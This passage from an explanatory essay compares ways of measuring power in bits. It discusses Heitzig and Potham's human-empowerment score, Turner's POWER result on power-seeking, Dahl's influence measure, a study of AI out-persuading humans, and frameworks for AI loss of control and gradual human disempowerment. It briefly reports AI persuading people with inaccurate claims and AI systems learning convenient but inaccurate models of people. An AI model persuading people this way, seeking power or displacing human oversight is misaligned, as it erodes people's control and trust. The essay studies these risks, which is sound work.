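where A is the action and S is the outcome. The formula subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know the action. For the same levers with ζ = 2, it gives 0.531 − 0.469 = 0.06 bits, well below their score of 0.70. Power can also be lower than capacity when ζ = 2, as with the coin tosses.

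The guarantee also fails if the person can't identify the best action. The unlabelled levers have a capacity of 1 bit but give the person 0 bits of power, even with ζ = 1. For choices over several steps, Heitzig and Potham only conjecture that similar inequalities hold.

### What the score assumes about people

To compute capacity, an analyst needs to know only what each action would do. For Heitzig and Potham's score, the analyst also has to predict how a person would act under every goal they might have, including goals nobody has ever seen them pursue. In Heitzig and Potham's example model of human behavior, people act partly from habit and partly by choosing better actions more often than worse ones, and their beliefs about what others will do reflect social norms.

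These assumptions can change what a helpful AI system would do. An assistant that maximized capacity would have no reason to label the levers, because the capacity is 1 bit with or without labels. But with ζ = 2, labels raise the person's power from −1 bit to 1 bit.

Under these assumptions, adding options can also reduce a person's power. Suppose a person picks the option they want ten times as often as any other single option, and that ζ = 2. With two options, they get what they want 91 percent of the time, and their power is 0.73 bits. Their power peaks at 1.47 bits with nine options, although they succeed only 56 percent of the time. With 100 options, they succeed 9 percent of the time and their power is −0.25 bits, while the capacity is 6.64 bits.

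But this depends on how errors grow with the length of the menu. Someone who can search an alphabetical list might find any one of 100 items almost every time, so an assistant that shortened the list to nine would take useful options away.

Some of the assumptions are deliberately unrealistic. In the 2025 version, people expect an AI system to take whichever action is worst for their goal, among those it hasn't committed to avoiding. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to give the system a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons correctly. The assumption may be a good way to design an assistant, but it could lead to a poor estimate of how much power people have now.

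A mistaken model can also hide a person's lack of power. The unlabelled levers score 1 bit if the analyst wrongly believes that the person knows which lever is which. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could lead an AI system to "convenient" but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour, and they call for independent attempts to find such faults.

Sen's objection also applies to this score. All goals count equally, so if each dish on the diner's menu is a goal, eight dishes with nuts still give her 3 bits of power. Splitting one goal into several variations raises the score too. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could weight goals by how likely the person is to have them, which would remove most of the credit for dishes with nuts. But the system would then have to learn about people's actual goals, which Heitzig and Potham had hoped to avoid.

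When several people are involved, Heitzig and Potham combine their scores with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum covers everyone and ξ (the Greek letter xi) determines how strongly the total favours people with little power. Recall the assistant that could close a door to take a user from 4 options to 16 and a bystander from 2 options to 1. Closing it raises the plain sum of bits, but with ξ = 1, P falls from 0.42 to −0.09, so the assistant would leave the door open. No gain for the user, however large, could make up for the bystander's loss. This protection comes from Heitzig and Potham's choice of axioms, and they acknowledge that some of these may seem extreme.

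### Averaging over goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and co-authors defined a measure they called POWER. It assumes that an agent's goal comes at random from a given distribution and that the agent then pursues it as well as anyone could. POWER is the average value the agent attains. Here a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state, so some outcomes can be better than others and not just successes or failures. In symbols,

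POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in the current state, V(s) is the most total reward the agent can expect from that state on, and γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces a reward. Subtracting R(s) removes credit for a reward the agent already has, and the fraction in front puts the total on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose an agent chooses once among k outcomes, is sure to get the one it chooses, and keeps it forever. The reward for each outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. On average, the best outcome has a reward of k/(k + 1), so POWER is 0.5 with one outcome, 0.667 with two and 0.889 with eight. As with Arrow's method, if we don't know the agent's goals, we end up ranking situations by the number of options they offer.

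If we know more about the goals, we can use a different distribution. Suppose any dish with nuts is worth 0 to the diner, and a dish without nuts is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The menu of eight dishes gives her a POWER of 0, and the menu of two gives her 0.5. This ranks the restaurants correctly, but the result is an average reward rather than a number of bits, and it depends on the distribution we choose.

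POWER also depends on reliability. It is 0.667 for two levers that always work and 0.633 for two that work 90 percent of the time. But it assumes the best possible action, so it is also 0.667 when the levers are unlabelled, although someone who has to guess would average only 0.5.

This assumption suits the measure's original purpose, which was to study what highly capable agents would do. Turner and co-authors proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The assumption is less suitable for measuring what ordinary people can achieve, and Heitzig and Potham's model of human behaviour is meant to address this.

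### Information needed to survive

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert took another approach to value in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018). They defined semantic information as the part of a system's information about its surroundings that helps it continue to exist. Their measure covers the information a system has rather than the effects it can produce, but it separates useful bits from useless ones without a list of goals.

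A system's semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information with its environment that would let it persist as well as it does with all of that information. To compute it, one scrambles some of the correlations between the system and its environment and works out whether the system would then be less likely to persist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure persistence by the entropy of the system's later states, because a living thing stays within a narrow range of states, while a dead one can decay into many more.

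Suppose a jay has hidden its winter seeds in one of four places and remembers which. It also remembers which of eight songs its neighbour sang last. If all the possibilities are equally likely, the jay has 2 + 3 = 5 bits of information about its surroundings. Scrambling its memory of the song would do it no harm. But if it has time to dig in only one place, scrambling its memory of the seeds would leave it hungry three times in four. Only the 2 bits about the seeds therefore count as semantic information.

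Persistence is a reasonable substitute for value when we study jays or bacteria, but people also want other things. A poem someone knows by heart adds no semantic information if they would live just as long without it. When someone runs into a burning house to save a child, knowing which room the child is in may even reduce the rescuer's chance of survival, although nothing else they know matters more to them.

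## Influence through other people, and influence that lasts

People, unlike light switches, can refuse what others ask of them. Political scientists have tried to measure influence over people since the 1950s, mostly without bits.

### Power as a change in probability

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl described power as getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Someone who stands on a street corner and orders motorists to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A police officer who makes them turn off their usual route does have power over them.

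Dahl thought that a full statement about someone's power needs four parts. For a US president dealing with the Senate, they might be:

- the base, meaning the resources the president can draw on, such as a veto or the right to appoint judges;
- the means, or how the president uses them, such as a threat or a promise;
- the scope, meaning the responses the president can affect, such as votes on taxes;
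- the amount, or how much the president's action changes the probability of a response.

He defined the amount as

M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability of the response if the actor acts and p₂ is the probability if the actor doesn't. Suppose the Senate has a 40 percent chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for this on television, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Then M is 0.3. In another of Dahl's examples, a student called Jones has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, which rises to 99 percent if Dahl threatens to fail him. Here M is 0.98.

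The capacities are 0.092 bits for the president and 0.919 bits for Dahl. With two actions and two responses, M and capacity are each zero exactly when the response doesn't depend on the action. But they can rank people differently. Suppose Ana can raise a plan's chance of approval from 0 to 30 percent, and Ben can raise another plan's chance from 30 to 70 percent. Ben has the higher M, 0.4 compared with 0.3, because he changes his plan's chances more. Ana has the higher capacity, 0.177 bits compared with 0.119, because approval of her plan proves that she acted.

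Capacity also ignores the direction of an effect. Dahl imagined a son who would normally stay at home but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. The father's M is −1, but his capacity is 1 bit. Riker (1964) pointed out in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* that negative power is still an ability to influence, since a father who expects this reaction can ask for the opposite of what he wants.

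Comparing power over different people and tasks is harder. Dahl could get ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the local police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought any answer to who had more power would be arbitrary, because there is no valid way to combine scope, number of people and change in probability.

Bits do give an answer. If Dahl can decide separately whether to summon each student, he has 10 bits. If drivers always overstay unless the police intervene, each car gives the police 0.322 bits, as with the lever that moves half the time, so the police overtake Dahl at 32 cars. But this answer treats attending an exam and moving a car as equally important. It would also treat control over the opinions of 49 undergraduates as equal to control over the votes of 49 senators, which Dahl specifically rejected. Bits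 don't supply a common standard for political power. Baldwin notes in *Power and International Relations* that money provides one for purchasing power, but that political power has no equivalent.

### What it costs to command and to refuse

Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining games*, argued that a measure of power should include costs as well as effects. These are the actor's cost of acquiring or using power and the other person's cost of refusing, the second of which he called the strength of the actor's power. He developed a separate measure, based on game theory, for cases where each side can put pressure on the other.

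An information measure can account for the actor's costs by limiting how often the actor takes expensive actions. Suppose a union decides each month whether to strike, and a strike always closes the plant. If strikes cost the union nothing, it has 1 bit of influence per month. If it can afford to strike only one month in ten, it has 0.469 bits. But this calculation covers only actual strikes, and a union that gets what it wants by threatening to strike may never have to pay for one.

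The consequences of refusing are harder to include. Suppose two managers can each get an employee to either work late or go home. One would be mildly disappointed by a refusal, and the other would fire the employee. If the employee always complies, both managers have 1 bit of influence. Their scores differ only if we add harsher demands to the list of actions, such as working every weekend, which only the second manager could enforce.

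The table shows where each part of power appears in a measure in bits:

| Part of power | Place in the calculation |
|---|---|
| Base | None, except through the actions it makes possible |
| Means | The list of actions |
| Scope | The choice of outcome |
| Amount | The information passed, without its direction |
| Number of people | Bits add up if the actor can influence each person separately |
| Cost to the actor | A limit on how often the actor takes costly actions |
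| Cost of refusing | None, unless the actions include harsher demands |

### Changing what people believe or want

Suppose one café owner can take tea off the menu, and another can run an advertisement that puts all the regular customers off tea. Both owners decide whether their customers drink tea in the café, so both have 1 bit. But the first owner's customers would still want tea and might go elsewhere for it, while the second owner's would refuse it even at home. Counting what customers drink at home wouldn't raise the second owner's figure above 1 bit, because the owner still has only two actions.

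According to Baldwin, the political theorist Steven Lukes called this a third "face" of power, in addition to winning open decisions and keeping issues off the agenda. A measure based on people's goals can also miss it, because the second café's customers get what they now want, as does Bob, who came to prefer farming after the government banned medical education.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI systems change people's minds, with a total of 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

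| Persuader | Increase in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

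The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human lengths and speeds, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Groups of persuaders that made more claims also tended to have more effect. This pattern is consistent with the AI persuading people by making more claims, but doesn't prove it, since the limits also changed the length and timing of the messages.

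The researchers' measure is close to Dahl's, because it compares what people think after someone tries to persuade them with what they would have thought otherwise. If a 13-point shift raises a person's chance of voting yes from 50 to 63 percent, the persuader's choice of whether to speak to that person has a capacity of 0.012 bits. Half the shift would give 0.003 bits, a quarter as much, so bits exaggerate the gap between persuaders when effects are small. The figures also look tiny, although a persuader who could shift every voter by 13 points would easily decide a close election.

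A measure in bits would be more useful for finding out how many different positions a persuader could bring someone to hold, which these experiments didn't test. Researchers could ask the AI to argue for one of several policies, chosen at random, and see how well they can tell from the person's final opinion which one it was.

Measuring in bits can also help show whether persuasion brings people closer to the facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. Suppose a patient always follows a doctor's advice about whether to take a drug, and a test is equally likely to show that the drug would help or harm. The doctor has 1 bit of capacity over the patient's decision, however the doctor chooses what to advise. If the doctor follows the test, 1 bit also passes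 from the test to the decision, compared with 0 bits if the doctor ignores the test and tosses a coin.

### Orders that thousands carry out

Suppose an engineer can open 1,000 floodgates with one switch, and a minister can order 1,000 gatekeepers to open the same gates by hand. If every gatekeeper obeys, the engineer and the minister each have 1 bit of control. But each gatekeeper can also choose whether to open their gate, so together the gatekeepers have 1,000 bits, and the minister's control lasts only as long as they obey.

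Suppose each gatekeeper has a 1 percent chance of ignoring an order to open, independently of the others, and always obeys an order to keep the gate shut. If the minister orders the gates opened, about 990 of them open. Anyone who sees the gates can tell which order the minister gave, so the capacity is very close to 1 bit. But the chance that all 1,000 gates open is about 1 in 23,000.

Now suppose the gatekeepers act together, and all refuse one time in a hundred. The capacity falls slightly, to 0.96 bits, but an order to open now opens every gate 99 percent of the time. If the minister needs all the gates open, this workforce is the better one, even though its capacity is lower.

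It can also be hard to tell whose order people are carrying out. Dahl describes a company whose president announces policies that the other officials immediately adopt, but every policy turns out to have come from the head of sales. If the president always announces what the head of sales proposes, changing either person's choice would change the policy, so each has capacity over it. But the variation in policy comes from the head of sales, because the president has the authority to choose a different policy and isn't using it.

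Dahl ran into a related problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions matched their votes. A "chameleon" who guessed how the majority would vote and voted the same way could come top without influencing anyone. So could a "satellite" who always copied a powerful colleague. Dahl proposed observing what senators did before the vote, but he acknowledged that records of this rarely exist. The mutual information between a senator's votes and the results has the same problem.

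### Having an effect without being in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Someone who wins a fair lottery isn't in control either, because they couldn't win reliably.

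Under this definition, a person can have a large effect without being in control. Suppose a clerk presses an unmarked key and accidentally halts a stock exchange. As with the unlabelled levers, the capacity is 1 bit, but the clerk can't use it to achieve a goal.

Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. The system may include people with goals of their own. The Apollo programme, for example, needed up to 400,000 workers to achieve the US government's goal of putting a person on the moon. Similarly, a delivery company depends on drivers who make their own decisions about each trip.

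To be in control, according to the researchers, an entity needs four things:

- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting;
- enough possible responses to deal with disturbances, as in Ashby's law;
- goals that fit together, including those of the people it relies on.

Bits work well for measuring the range of an entity's responses and how much information the loop carries, but they don't show whether the entity can still choose its goals or whether the people it relies on share those goals. An advertisement that changes what people want, or a workforce that stops believing in its task, can therefore change who is in control without changing the capacity in bits.

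The researchers also argue that people can lose control to AI without the AI gaining any. One of their examples is a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. A measure in bits can represent this as noise, because the court's verdicts carry less information about who is guilty, even if nobody else has more influence over them.

The definition doesn't produce a number, because Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. People who have lost most of their options could therefore still seem to be in control if they set only easy goals. The researchers do count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a partial loss of control, but someone has to judge which goals are productive.

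### Choices that can't be undone

Suppose one town council can close its bridge by putting up a barrier, and another can close its bridge only by demolishing it. If we measure influence by whether traffic is crossing that same evening, each council has 1 bit. The two may still score the same a year later, because the barrier may still be there. Measuring over a longer period shows how long an effect lasts, but not whether anyone could have ended it sooner.

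Measuring what later councils could do shows the difference. If they decide once a year whether to open the bridge, the barrier leaves them 1,024 possible patterns over ten years, or 10 bits, while demolition leaves them only one, or 0 bits. In practice, they could rebuild the bridge if they had enough money, so it helps to report the cost and time needed to reverse a choice along with the number of bits.

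The effects of persuasion seem to be much less lasting than those of demolition. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

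But a temporary change of mind can have a permanent result if someone acts on it before it fades. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, but the charity could still keep what people had given the first time. Similarly, a campaign needs to change people's minds only until election day.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as people having lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and permanently lost any realistic means of getting it back. The paper uses a scale from 0 to 1 for human agency, but only as conceptual shorthand. A low value describes people's influence at one time, so it doesn't show whether they could recover it or how it is divided among them.

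### Tracking a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this influence without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work, people could lose bargaining power, and institutions would have less reason to meet people's needs.

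To detect this, the researchers propose indicators instead of a single measure:

- in the economy, AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision;
- in culture, the share of widely consumed content that people create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems are;
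- in politics, how complex laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and how well democratic processes still affect results.

Some of these have useful starting points. The researchers note that labour has received about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70 percent. But they acknowledge that many of the systems they want to track lack an outside reference point for judging how well those systems serve people.

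Measuring people's share of influence can reveal a loss that a measure in bits would miss. Suppose people direct £70 of every £100 spent in an economy. Later, the economy is ten times as large, and people direct £140 of every £1,000. Their spending has doubled and they may have more products to choose from, so their capacity as consumers may have risen, but their share has fallen from 70 to 14 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, to distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs.

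Shares can also be misleading because they don't show whose goals a decision serves. Suppose an AI system makes 90 percent of a company's purchases but always follows limits that a manager sets and can change. At another company, an AI system prepares the purchase orders and a manager signs every one without reading it. The AI's share of final decisions looks much higher at the first company, although the manager there has more control. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish useful assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question.

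An experiment could tell these two companies apart. Changing the first manager's instructions would change the purchases, while the second manager would sign different orders if given them. This experiment would work for a sample of decisions within a company, but nobody can run it on a whole economy or culture, where it is far easier to collect indicators.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in people's real use of language models. These patterns give more direct evidence about individuals than AI's share of GDP can, but it is harder to draw conclusions about society from them, because the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and structural. The paper suggests one way the disempowerment of individuals could be connected to that larger loss. If teams of people and AI systems produce work that reflects human values less well than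 people working alone, but do it more efficiently, competition could spread that work through the economy and culture.
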